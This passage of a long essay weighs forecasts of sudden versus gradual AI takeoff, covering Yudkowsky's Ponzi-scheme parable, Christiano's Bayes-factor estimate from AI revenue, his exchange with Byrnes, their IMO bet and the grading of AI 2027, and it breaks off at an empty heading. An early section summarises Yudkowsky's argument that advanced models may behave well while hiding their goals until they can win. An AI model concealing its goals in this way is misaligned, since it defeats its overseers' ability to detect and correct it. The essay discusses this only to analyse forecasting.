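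*AI 2027* shows that people who expect superintelligence soon can make testable forecasts. But making them was easier for Kokotajlo than it would be for Yudkowsky or Byrnes. *AI 2027* describes growth that accelerates visibly for years, so critics have plenty to check. A forecaster who expects a sudden jump from an ordinary-looking trend can make fewer predictions that critics could check before the jump.

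### The fraudster's track record

Yudkowsky (2024) had answered this kind of criticism two months before Barnett's comment, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. He tells a parable about a spokesperson for a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. Everyone who has invested with its founder, Bernie Bankman, has received 144% of their money back after two years, a return of 20% a year. The spokesperson says that pure observation therefore shows the next investors will get the same, and that anyone who doubts it is relying on elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives.

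A character called the Epistemologist replies that the past returns have been observed, but predicting future returns from them requires a theory of where the money comes from. Bankman may be investing well, or he may be paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The two theories fit the record equally well, and nobody has observed him doing either.

The spokesperson then calls the fraud theory unfalsifiable, because the Epistemologist can't say whether the company will collapse within two years. The Epistemologist answers that if the chance of collapse is 50%, saying 0% is no more scientific just because it is easier to refute. Someone who picks up a coin in the street shouldn't assume it always lands heads, even though a single tail would refute that theory and no result would refute the theory that the coin is fair.

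The coin example also shows when a riskier theory deserves credit. If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, the theory that it always lands heads has passed a test that a fair coin would pass only once in 1,024 tries. Trend forecasts likewise gain credit when they succeed and lose it when they fail.

A third character, the Scientist, asks whether it isn't still more empirical to expect the future to resemble the past. The Epistemologist grants that this is the right approach for the mass of an electron. An electron has no known parts, and nobody has other evidence that its mass will change. Investment funds are different, because people know a lot about them besides their past returns.

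Yudkowsky applies the parable to AI's behaviour, not its capabilities. He sketches five stages, from models too simple to think about harming people to models that hide their goals until they can win, and argues that good behaviour in the early stages is little evidence of good behaviour in the last. But the general point also applies to capability trends. Anyone who extends METR's line, for example, assumes that companies will keep adding chips and researchers as quickly as before, and should state that assumption.

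### Where critics say the parable fails

One reviewer of the parable had looked for real examples of the spokesperson's argument, found none, and doubted that anyone makes it. Another reader offered the Mechanize essay as an example. The reviewer replied that Barnett and colleagues work out what the theory of alien motives predicts and compare that with how models behave, rather than dismissing theory as mere words. That is a fair defence of their method. The essay does use "unfalsifiable" as a criticism, but it also gives reasons to think the theory false.

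Trend forecasters are mostly unlike the spokesperson too. METR publishes error bars, and the AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on computing power and algorithms instead of just extending a line. The parable is a good objection only to someone who says that a trend needs no explanation.

A more serious objection is that people understand fraud much better than AI takeoff. A fund that earns nothing can keep paying back 144% of each deposit after two years only if new deposits grow by about 20% a year. If it took in $10 million in its first year, it would need about $380 million a year after 20 years and about $90 billion a year after 50. So it has to collapse eventually, even though nobody can name the year. An auditor can also test the fraud theory before the collapse by checking whether the investments exist.

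No account of takeoff is as well tested as trend-based forecasts. The closest is the model of the AI research loop, but most estimates of its key ratio leave open whether progress would accelerate or fade. A new method might cause a jump instead, but it can't be examined before someone invents it.

Commenters on the parable also argued about which past cases to use for comparison. An investor judging Bankman can look at his own record or at the records of everyone who has offered unusually good returns, and common sense is enough to choose the second. The choice is much harder for AI. AI Impacts compared it with other technologies, where large jumps are uncommon, while Yudkowsky gives most weight to the arrival of humans. One commenter added that far more machine-learning experts doubt the case for AI doom than professional economists believe in Ponzi schemes. Yudkowsky therefore can't treat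 the sceptical experts as obviously mistaken, though they may still be wrong.

The Epistemologist's own rule is to accept an argument from past cases only if there is just one defensible group of past cases to compare with, and the new case is as similar to them as they are to each other. Takeoff fails both conditions. This weakens the argument from ordinary technologies, but it weakens the argument from human evolution at least as much, since there is only one such case.

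### Hard to check and false are different things

In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton gives atomic theory as an example of a true theory that people couldn't test for most of its history, because atoms were supposed to be too small to detect. Norton considers this a weakness of the theory at the time, but thinks it would have been crude to put atoms in the same category as the spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism.

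In an online discussion of similar cases, one writer imagined people who had lived their whole lives in an underground bunker. They would probably conclude that things just fall down. Newton's idea that all objects attract each other would seem stranger and more complicated, and nothing around them would appear to support it. Somebody replied that the bunker's residents could test the idea by measuring the tiny pull between heavy weights, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s. So a theory that looks untestable may be testable by an experiment that nobody has thought of yet.

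A participant in that discussion also pointed out that if a claim is untestable, so is its denial, and untestability can't be evidence against both. This applies in the years before any takeoff, when neither people who expect a jump nor people who rule one out can show they are right.

The lack of tests should still limit how confident anyone is. Another participant suggested that a claim is suspicious when people can't check it in practice but its defenders hold it with high confidence. If one person gives a sudden takeoff a 20% chance and another gives it 95%, and both expect the same events until it happens, nothing they observe before then will bring them closer together. Their difference comes entirely from how much they trust arguments about reactors, chimpanzees and research loops, all of which well-informed people dispute. These arguments can reasonably support a substantial probability,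 but they are too contested to support 95%, or near-certainty that progress will stay smooth.

### How to make the view testable

A defender who wants the view to face a test before takeoff has to name a measure, a threshold on it and a date. What to name depends on what the defender thinks will cause the sudden step. The thresholds in this table are only illustrations:

| Expected cause | Measure | Prediction | What would count against it |
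|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does AI research | Speed of AI progress at the leading company, compared with its rate before October 2025 | Goes from twice to ten times that rate within a year, before the end of 2032 | Several years spent between twice and ten times, or no tenfold rate by the end of 2032 |
| A new method unlike language models | Whether language models can run AI research without people | They still can't at the end of 2032 | They can by then |
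| Either | Annual growth of world output | Stays below 6% until superintelligence arrives, or through 2032 if it hasn't arrived by then | A year of 10% growth before superintelligence |

The prediction about research speed could soon be tested, because METR estimates that Anthropic's research pace is already 1.9 times the earlier rate. If the pace rose slowly from there, say to three times after two years and five times after four, people who expect the research loop to cause a sudden takeoff would have good reason to change their minds. But outsiders would need Anthropic to keep sharing its data.

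The prediction about language models tests only part of Byrnes's view. If language models took over AI research, he would be wrong to see them as mere research aids. If they didn't, his view would gain some support, but so would the view that progress will stall. Neither result would show whether a new method could become superintelligent within two years.

Output growth would distinguish the sudden view from Christiano's, but slow adoption of AI can also keep growth low. A year of 10% growth caused by AI would therefore be strong evidence against a sudden takeoff, but a year of 3% growth would be only weak evidence for one.

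Defenders should also say beforehand which ability they think is decisive, since a broad index can hide a leap in a single ability, as Epoch's index did with ARC-AGI-3. If they wait until afterwards, almost any year's results will offer both a jump they can point to and a smooth curve their critics can point to.

Defenders who say they don't know when the takeoff will come can still make a testable prediction by giving each year a probability or tying the prediction to another event. For example, someone could predict that AI won't raise growth in world output above 6% before it can do half of all AI research. Yudkowsky has accepted a measure, a threshold and a date at least once, in a bet with Christiano about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that bet was only about how soon AI would reach a certain level in mathematics.

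## How much smooth progress should count against a sudden takeoff

Nobody can refute the sudden-takeoff view if its defender names no measure, threshold or date. Years of smooth progress might still make the view less probable, and Christiano has tried to calculate by how much.

He uses a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the old odds by this factor gives the new odds. If two hypotheses each start with a 50% chance, an observation three times as probable under the first moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, giving the first a 75% chance.

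In Christiano's example, Alice thinks the world will end at time *t* = 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1. Alice is certain the world will last until *t* = 0.5, and Bob gives that a 50% chance. If it does, the Bayes factor is 2, so even odds become 2 to 1 in Alice's favour. If it lasts until *t* = 0.9, which Bob thinks is 10% likely, the odds become 10 to 1.

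Bob's theory can only become less likely until the world ends. Christiano expected people to object that no evidence of this kind could ever support a sudden takeoff, and answered that this is just how the evidence works. The arithmetic supports him. Someone who starts with even odds has a 75% chance of seeing the probability of Alice's theory rise to 67% by *t* = 0.5, and a 25% chance of seeing it drop to zero, which would prove Bob right. These outcomes average 50%, the starting probability, so the test isn't biased against Bob.

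Gradualists are in Alice's position, because they expect AI to pass through every level of economic importance before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a sudden takeoff are in Bob's position if they think it could begin at any of those levels.

### Christiano's revenue calculation

Christiano applied this reasoning to AI revenue in an online exchange with Steven Byrnes in 2023. On the gradual view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. On the sudden view they will earn less, but its defenders don't say how much less. Christiano supposed that the figure could be anywhere from $10 million a year, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just below the gradual view's figure. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold steps in that range gets a sixth of it.

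He guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two of the six tenfold steps up from $10 million, so on the sudden view there was a one-third chance that the takeoff would already have happened. The probability of reaching $1 billion without a takeoff was therefore two thirds on the sudden view and 1 on the gradual view, which gives a Bayes factor of 3/2 in favour of a gradual takeoff. At $100 billion, AI revenue has climbed four of the six steps, and the factor is 3.

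Christiano complained that people who expect a sudden takeoff weren't accepting this revenue growth as evidence against their view, and said that Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him. He thought the gradual view almost implies that revenue will grow this way, while the sudden view practically amounts to "anything goes" until the very end.

The calculation compares only two hypotheses, and both assume that growth will eventually become explosive. It also depends on the level of revenue and not on the date. If revenue reached $100 billion and stayed there for ten years, the factor would still be 3, although such a long plateau would be evidence against the view that language models will transform the economy gradually. The plateau would also support the view that language models will stall and a new method will cause the takeoff, so Bob's position is not quite as hopeless as the example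 suggests.

### The figures at the end of 2026

In 2023, Christiano thought it was easy to see how the technology of the time could earn $10–100 billion a year. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which projects recent sales over a full year, is now more than $100 billion.

OpenAI's revenue run rate was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Anthropic's was $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month, according to its IPO filing, as reported in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

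The total is about $131 billion a year, which uses up 69% of the probability in Christiano's calculation and gives a Bayes factor of about 3.2 against a sudden takeoff. If someone gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) before AI earned any significant revenue, dividing those odds by 3.2 lowers the chance to about 12%.

Both run rates are rough. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) calls the measure informal, and the two companies calculate it differently. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

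The companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, and OpenAI doesn't. Early reports put OpenAI's September run rate at nearly $70 billion, but in October Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes most of the difference to an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's.

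These differences have little effect on the calculation because it uses a logarithmic scale. With $70 billion for OpenAI, the factor rises from 3.2 to 3.3. Using revenue the companies have already earned lowers it slightly, to 3.1. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and four quarters at that level would come to $108 billion. If all other AI companies combined earned another $108 billion, the factor would be about 3.8.

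Christiano suggested that spending might be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on unimportant accounting questions, such as whether a sale is within one company or between two. Spending would probably give a higher total. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash this year than it brings in. But even doubling the total would add only about 0.6 to the factor.

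### How the result depends on the assumed spread

How Christiano spread the probability matters much more than any error in the revenue figures. The table uses $131 billion throughout and starts from a 30% chance of a sudden takeoff.

| Where the sudden view puts its probability | Share used up | Bayes factor | The 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion, log scale | 69% | 3.2 | 12% |
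| $10 million to $100 trillion, log scale | 59% | 2.4 | 15% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion, log scale | 53% | 2.1 | 17% |
| $10 million to $10 trillion, evenly by dollar | 1.3% | 1.01 | 30% |
| Entirely above $1 trillion | 0% | 1 | 30% |

Christiano offered the $100 trillion ceiling as a more generous alternative. He said that by his usual definition the question isn't technically settled until AI earns about that much, although a sudden takeoff would already be considerably less feasible at $10 trillion. World output last year was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so the lower ceiling is about 8% of the world economy, the higher one is about 85%, and the two companies' combined revenue is about 0.1%.

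The row that starts at $1 billion also applies to anyone who arrived at their 30% in 2023. They already knew that AI earned about $1 billion a year, so only the growth since then is new evidence. Using the full factor of 3.2 would count the first billion twice.

Spreading the probability on a logarithmic scale suits someone who has no idea whether AI will earn millions or trillions of dollars a year before a sudden takeoff. Spreading it evenly by dollar almost removes the update, because $131 billion is a tiny part of $10 trillion. But the even spread is hard to defend because it implies a 90% chance that AI will earn more than $1 trillion a year before a sudden takeoff, which hardly fits the idea of a small team surprising the world.

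In the last row, smooth progress doesn't count against the sudden view until revenue passes $1 trillion, but after that the evidence against it grows quickly. If the probability of a takeoff is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, reaching about $3.2 trillion without one would count against the view by a factor of 2, and reaching $10 trillion without one would refute it. This position can be tested, but someone who holds it needs a reason why AI can earn $1 trillion a year without a takeoff but not $10 trillion.

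### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes rejected the whole procedure. He thought a fast takeoff was probable, meaning that less than two years would pass between AGI algorithms becoming widely understood and the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything. But he didn't count language models as early AGI, so he thought Christiano was only asking how much money one kind of ordinary software would make. In his view, the fast-takeoff hypothesis doesn't answer that question, and Christiano had made up the answer he attributed to it.

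He compared this to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law doesn't imply any particular half-life. It would be a mistake to claim that the law therefore assigns equal probability to every order of magnitude between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to treat the measured value as evidence against it. A physicist would predict the half-life from other knowledge of nuclear physics, and would not trust conservation of energy any less because it didn't help.

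Byrnes distinguished the fast-takeoff hypothesis from its holders' other beliefs. He would forecast AI revenue from what current systems do, how he expects them to improve and how large the relevant markets are. His belief in a fast takeoff would affect that forecast no more than his belief in plate tectonics would. He therefore objected when Christiano assigned him a revenue range of $10 million to $10 trillion, which he had never proposed.

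Byrnes also argued that early revenue was too easy to predict to count as evidence. Tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, and he cited a figure of $60 billion a year for the language translation industry. He thought it would therefore have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year. In his view, Christiano's theory made an obvious prediction that AI would become a billion-dollar industry and a controversial one that it would become a $100 trillion industry. He thought people should more or less ignore the success of the first prediction and wait for evidence about the second.

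This is a good argument about the first billion. Accepting it means starting the range at $1 billion, which lowers the factor in the table from 3.2 to 2.1. But the argument has weakened as revenue has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than twice what Byrnes thought the whole translation industry was worth. In 2023 he called $1 billion a drop in the bucket compared with an information technology industry of more than $1 trillion a year, and $131 billion is harder to dismiss that way.

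Byrnes agreed that people surprised by language models, including himself, should change their minds. But he thought they should do so because of what the models can do, and that once they had, the revenue figure gave them no obvious reason to change their minds further. If he is right, forecasters who multiply a Bayes factor for revenue by another for benchmark scores are counting the same improvement in the models twice.

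### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that people can hold views about AGI without predicting how much language models will earn, but that a claim about takeoff speed is different. If weaker AI transforms the world before AGI exists, the takeoff is slow by definition, and AGI matters much less. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect that weaker AI won't transform the world first, so the claim is unlike conservation of energy, which doesn't determine tritium's half-life.

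That expectation implies a limit on revenue, even if Byrnes hadn't specified it. Christiano allowed that the limit might lie between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case the whole update would come late. He also said he didn't need Byrnes's permission to update. He was trying to work out what was true, and used other people's views as a source of hypotheses, whether or not they attached numbers to them.

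Byrnes then suggested that AI short of AGI might plateau at about the importance of the internet, the car or the printing press. This would be enormous by ordinary standards but wouldn't change much about how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano thought the view reasonable but asked for a probability distribution over where the plateau would be. He asked whether language models earning $10 billion a year, or $100 billion, would be no evidence at all against the view, and what principle would justify putting all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

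Byrnes and Christiano disagreed about the size of the internet's economic effect. Byrnes put it at more than $10 trillion, and Christiano thought it was less. By Byrnes's estimate, AI as important as the internet could reach Christiano's original ceiling and still leave room for AGI to arrive suddenly afterwards. Revenue and total economic effect differ, but the disagreement shows why the ceiling needs its own justification.

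Christiano thought nobody could have been sure beforehand that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or help software engineers, and he was still unsure whether one could do difficult debugging or design new machine-learning systems. He therefore preferred a broad distribution over where such systems would stop being useful. If AI kept becoming more useful every year, he would grow more sceptical that any fundamental limit exists. He warned that people who were "shameless enough" could go on saying, right up to the end, that each new ability wasn't real thinking.

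After some thought, Byrnes gave a partial answer. He still mostly expected language models to level off at a point where they help skilled people instead of replacing them, though he said he could be completely wrong. He gave no revenue figure, and a plateau of that kind could still be worth trillions, so his answer doesn't show how much evidence $131 billion provides.

### Whether current systems are early AGI

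Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether language models are early AGI. If they are, their revenue measures how far the technology that will eventually take off has already spread, and Christiano's calculation is roughly right. If superintelligence will come from a different method, that revenue shows only how much one kind of software earned beforehand.

Christiano had a separate argument that larger deep-learning systems would soon transform the world. He thought that fast growth in revenue and investment, together with AI's progress at real intellectual work, was almost certain if deep learning was going to transform the world, and had about a 25% chance otherwise, which he called generous. That gives a Bayes factor of about 4. He had raised his probability of such a transformation happening soon from 25% to 50%, slightly less than the 57% that a factor of 4 implies.

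Byrnes answered that pocket calculators also automate intellectual work. He thought an ordinary person would be astonished to hear that there was already direct evidence that language models would change the world more than electricity, aeroplanes, computer chips and the internet combined. Christiano replied that a claim can sound wild and still have evidence for it, and that people who follow technology had changed their minds a lot in the previous five years.

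How much to update against a sudden takeoff depends on the answer to this question. Suppose someone gives a sudden takeoff a 30% chance, split evenly between a jump by language models and a jump by a new method. If the factor of 3.2 applies only to the language-model half, the total falls to 22%, and more than three quarters of that is for a new method. If Christiano's factor of 4 also applies to the new-method half, the total falls to about 11%. Smooth revenue growth is therefore strongest as evidence against a sudden takeoff by language models, and someone who still expects a sudden takeoff should put more weight on a new method than before.

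Another participant in the exchange described a path that fits neither half neatly. A language model might become good enough, with human help, to search neuroscience papers for useful mechanisms and test them in new AI designs. Each success would make it better at finding the next, and it could then reach superintelligence in a few days. He thought a model at GPT-5's level could plausibly do this. No such takeoff followed GPT-5's release, but the argument could apply to a later model. Because the jump would come from one research ability, it could happen at almost any level of revenue, so the argument's defenders are in Bob's position.

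### The exception for very short timelines

Christiano granted that someone could realistically expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems. They might expect AGI very soon, for reasons unrelated to language models, and believe that weaker AI can't spread quickly enough to transform the economy first. They wouldn't have to believe in a plateau. Christiano thought that if Byrnes expected brain-like AGI in less than ten years, most of their disagreement would be about that timeline.

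How short the timeline has to be depends on how fast revenue grows. Revenue grew roughly fourfold a year, from about $1 billion in 2023 to $131 billion in late 2026. At that pace it would pass $2 trillion at the end of 2028 and reach $10 trillion about a year later. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can therefore accept the revenue trend and still expect a takeoff that is sudden by Christiano's measure. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff in 2035 has to explain why revenue will stop growing or grow much more slowly.

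If growth slowed and revenue only doubled every year from now on, it would take more than six years to reach $10 trillion. But OpenAI's two flat months are too few to establish a new trend, and Anthropic was still growing quickly in October.

The exception applies only to people who commit to an early date for AGI. Each year without AGI then counts against their view, however much AI companies earn.

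## How the near-term predictions and bets have turned out

Christiano had to guess how much AI could earn before a sudden takeoff because people who expected one had not given a figure. A bet avoids this problem because both sides have to commit to a probability before anyone knows the result. In November 2021, he offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose.

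### Looking for a disagreement

Yudkowsky thought the offer would be hard to take up, because they would both extrapolate the same straight-line trends for the next few years. Christiano replied that if they agreed about those years, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim afterwards that the world had looked the way he said it would. Christiano also doubted that they agreed, because he understood Yudkowsky to believe that crazy things happen in technology all the time, while he himself believed they were rare. He expected their forecasts to differ over enough events.

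He gave an example of how this might work. Suppose they found eight unlikely events, and he gave each a 4% chance while Yudkowsky gave each 12%. If the events are independent, the possible results are:

| Events that happen | Probability on Christiano's figures | Probability on Yudkowsky's figures | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
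| Two or more | 4% | 25% | 6.5 for Yudkowsky |

Christiano's rough figure for one event was 1.5. Even if all eight bets went his way, an observer who started at even odds would move only to 67% in his favour.

Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't find eight things to bet on. When they discussed machine translation, Christiano guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year and that this value would roughly double each year rather than grow tenfold. Yudkowsky said only that he wouldn't be especially surprised by a sudden spread into new areas, and Christiano replied that they would need something much more precise to bet on.

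Yudkowsky suggested three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and didn't expect the training run until after the main danger from AI had passed. He did expect the doubling, but a bet on it might take decades to settle. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and found none that would settle a bet in time.

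### The Olympiad bet

They did disagree about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions of four and a half hours (Epoch AI, 2025). Each problem is worth seven points, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold.

Yudkowsky suspected that AI could get much better at proving theorems if people put more effort into it. He said he wouldn't be at all surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. Someone then pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave an 8% chance that by 2025 an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that can win gold, and that their median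 date was 2039. Yudkowsky doubled their 8% to at least 16%.

Christiano at first put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025 below 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking up past contests and finding that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He set out the final terms of the bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

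| Event, in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold within the time limits | 8% | At least 16% |
| An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure |

The "hardest problem" was normally problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). The Grand Challenge also required the developers to publish the AI's code, but neither man wanted to bet on that. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit, not money.

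In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. But because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest under the substitution rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof also took several days.

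In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Neither solved problem 6, which this time counted as the hardest. Yudkowsky's side therefore won on gold, but the event to which Christiano had given 4%, an AI solving the hardest problem, didn't happen.

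Readers of Christiano's post disagreed at first about whether OpenAI's announcement met the terms. One thought it came close but didn't count yet, and another thought the capability only had to exist. A Manifold prediction market on the bet rose to 93% and later resolved in favour of gold, and Christiano confirmed the result.

### How much the gold medal revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the IMO medals won by AI systems revealed little about AI progress because of the particular problems set that year. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal.

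| Problem | Chen's rating | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, problem 1 | 5 | Solved |
| 2025, problems 4 and 5 | 15 each | Solved |
| 2025, problem 2 | 20 | Solved |
| 2025, problem 3 | 25 | Solved |
| A problem from the 2025 American olympiad | 30 | Google's Deep Think had solved it by May |
| Hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 | 40 | Solved |
| 2025, problem 6 | 50 | Unsolved |

The International Mathematical Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. The models solved the other five, which were all easier than problems AI had already solved, but not the sixth, which was much harder. The result therefore showed only that AI's ability lay somewhere in the wide range between medium and very hard problems. Epoch AI did see a gain in reliability, since the models had one attempt each and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

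Before the contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on what humans find difficult. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Models then solved problem 3, but only because it was unusually straightforward that year, so the event happened without the advance in ability it was meant to detect.

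This criticism is based on progress since May 2025, while the bet concerns progress since 2021. Compared with 2021, the result was a big surprise, and the easy problems explain little of it. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that a year later, several AI systems got every problem right, including the hardest. Harder problems in 2025 might have won Christiano the bet, but AI would still have beaten his expectations just a year later.

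*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, an online post, claims that the gold medal could have been predicted from METR's time horizons. OpenAI's o3 could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. The post's writer adds nine months of progress, including six for the delay between a company having a model and releasing it, and assumes that the time horizon for mathematics doubles every three months. That gives 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes contestants have per problem. One reader suspected that the writer had adjusted the calculation to fit the result. With a four-month doubling time, the answer falls to 95 minutes. Removing the six-month delay as well lowers it to 34 minutes, which is too short. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2021, because METR's measurements didn't exist then.

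### What one bit is worth

Christiano agreed that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is a factor of two in the odds, because Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. An observer who trusted both men equally beforehand would now give Yudkowsky's view a 67% probability.

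One reader thought even this was far too much and would have changed the odds by a factor of about 1.05. Neither man had studied the question for more than a few hours, so the result might show only whose quick guess was better. Christiano accepted that not updating much would be reasonable.

He had nevertheless said that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard, or sudden, takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would raise the second because such an early gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on who decides to try and how much engineering they do, and less on slow, smooth improvement as models grow. He would change his estimates less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

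The change from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is slightly more than one bit of evidence. That seems large given what Christiano said the bet could not test. AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate in 2021, so the bet couldn't show whether trends are reliable. The field had also attracted little investment, so a jump there wouldn't have contradicted his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

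The way AI reached gold gives him less reason to make the change. Two of the largest AI companies won with language models, the most crowded part of the field. A win by a small team using an unexpected method would have fitted Yudkowsky's picture well. The best AI result rose from four problems solved in 2024 to five in 2025 and six in 2026. That looks gradual, although different systems produced the three results and the series doesn't show how AI got from almost nothing to four.

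Most of the surprise was therefore about how fast AI progressed. One reader of the bet had given gold a 30% chance, on the intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, the medal favours that reader over Yudkowsky by nearly a factor of two, even though the reader had made no claim about takeoff. Another reader believed that most deep-learning researchers would have put the chance above 16%. Someone who expected fast, smooth progress could have predicted the medal at least as well as someone who expected a jump.

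### The grading of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario made far more predictions that could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario, compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened. It measures the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so a development that took twice as long as predicted would score 50%. Overall, progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

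| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged their predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as they expected. Giving every prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors considered computing power a less important sign of progress than what AI can do, so they averaged by category instead. This choice was reasonable, and it made their result look worse.

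The grade for progress on METR's time horizon depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical fast run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but 66% as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions also covered how much AI speeds up research on AI software, a measure that was complicated by a revised starting estimate. Suppose forecasters estimate that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.3 and predict a factor of 1.5 a year later. If they then decide that the original factor was really 1.1 and has since risen to 1.3, the gain matches their prediction, but measured from the old starting point there has been no progress. In a reply on Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* co-author said that a revision of this kind explained most of the very low grade on this measure.

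In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put the pace at 70–90%. Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The authors had removed older predictions from the set, including one about SWE-bench that they had missed badly, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that AI sped up. They also admitted that two predictions had clearly failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the share of the public that considered AI an important issue had barely moved in the survey they used.

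The AI 2027 team chose the measures, the weights and some of the estimates used to grade its own forecast, and it has a reputation to protect. One reader complained that the February grading scored the size of the leading company's head start without naming the company. Outsiders can be more generous, however. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, called the SWE-bench forecast "remarkably close" because a model reached 82% at the end of September, while the team itself called progress on that benchmark surprisingly slow. A critic of the review noted that the forecast covered only about four months, so even a short delay was a proportionally large error.

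Some of the scenario's predictions for 2026 can already be checked against figures cited earlier in the debate about revenue. In it, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October, but its stock market listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. The scenario also predicts that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. That happens to match METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, although METR didn't attribute the whole change to AI.

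If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it describes for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AI that could replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. These dates assume that the scenario is wrong only about speed. The authors doubted that the evidence available by the end of 2026 would be enough to tell with much confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

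### Who was wrong in which direction

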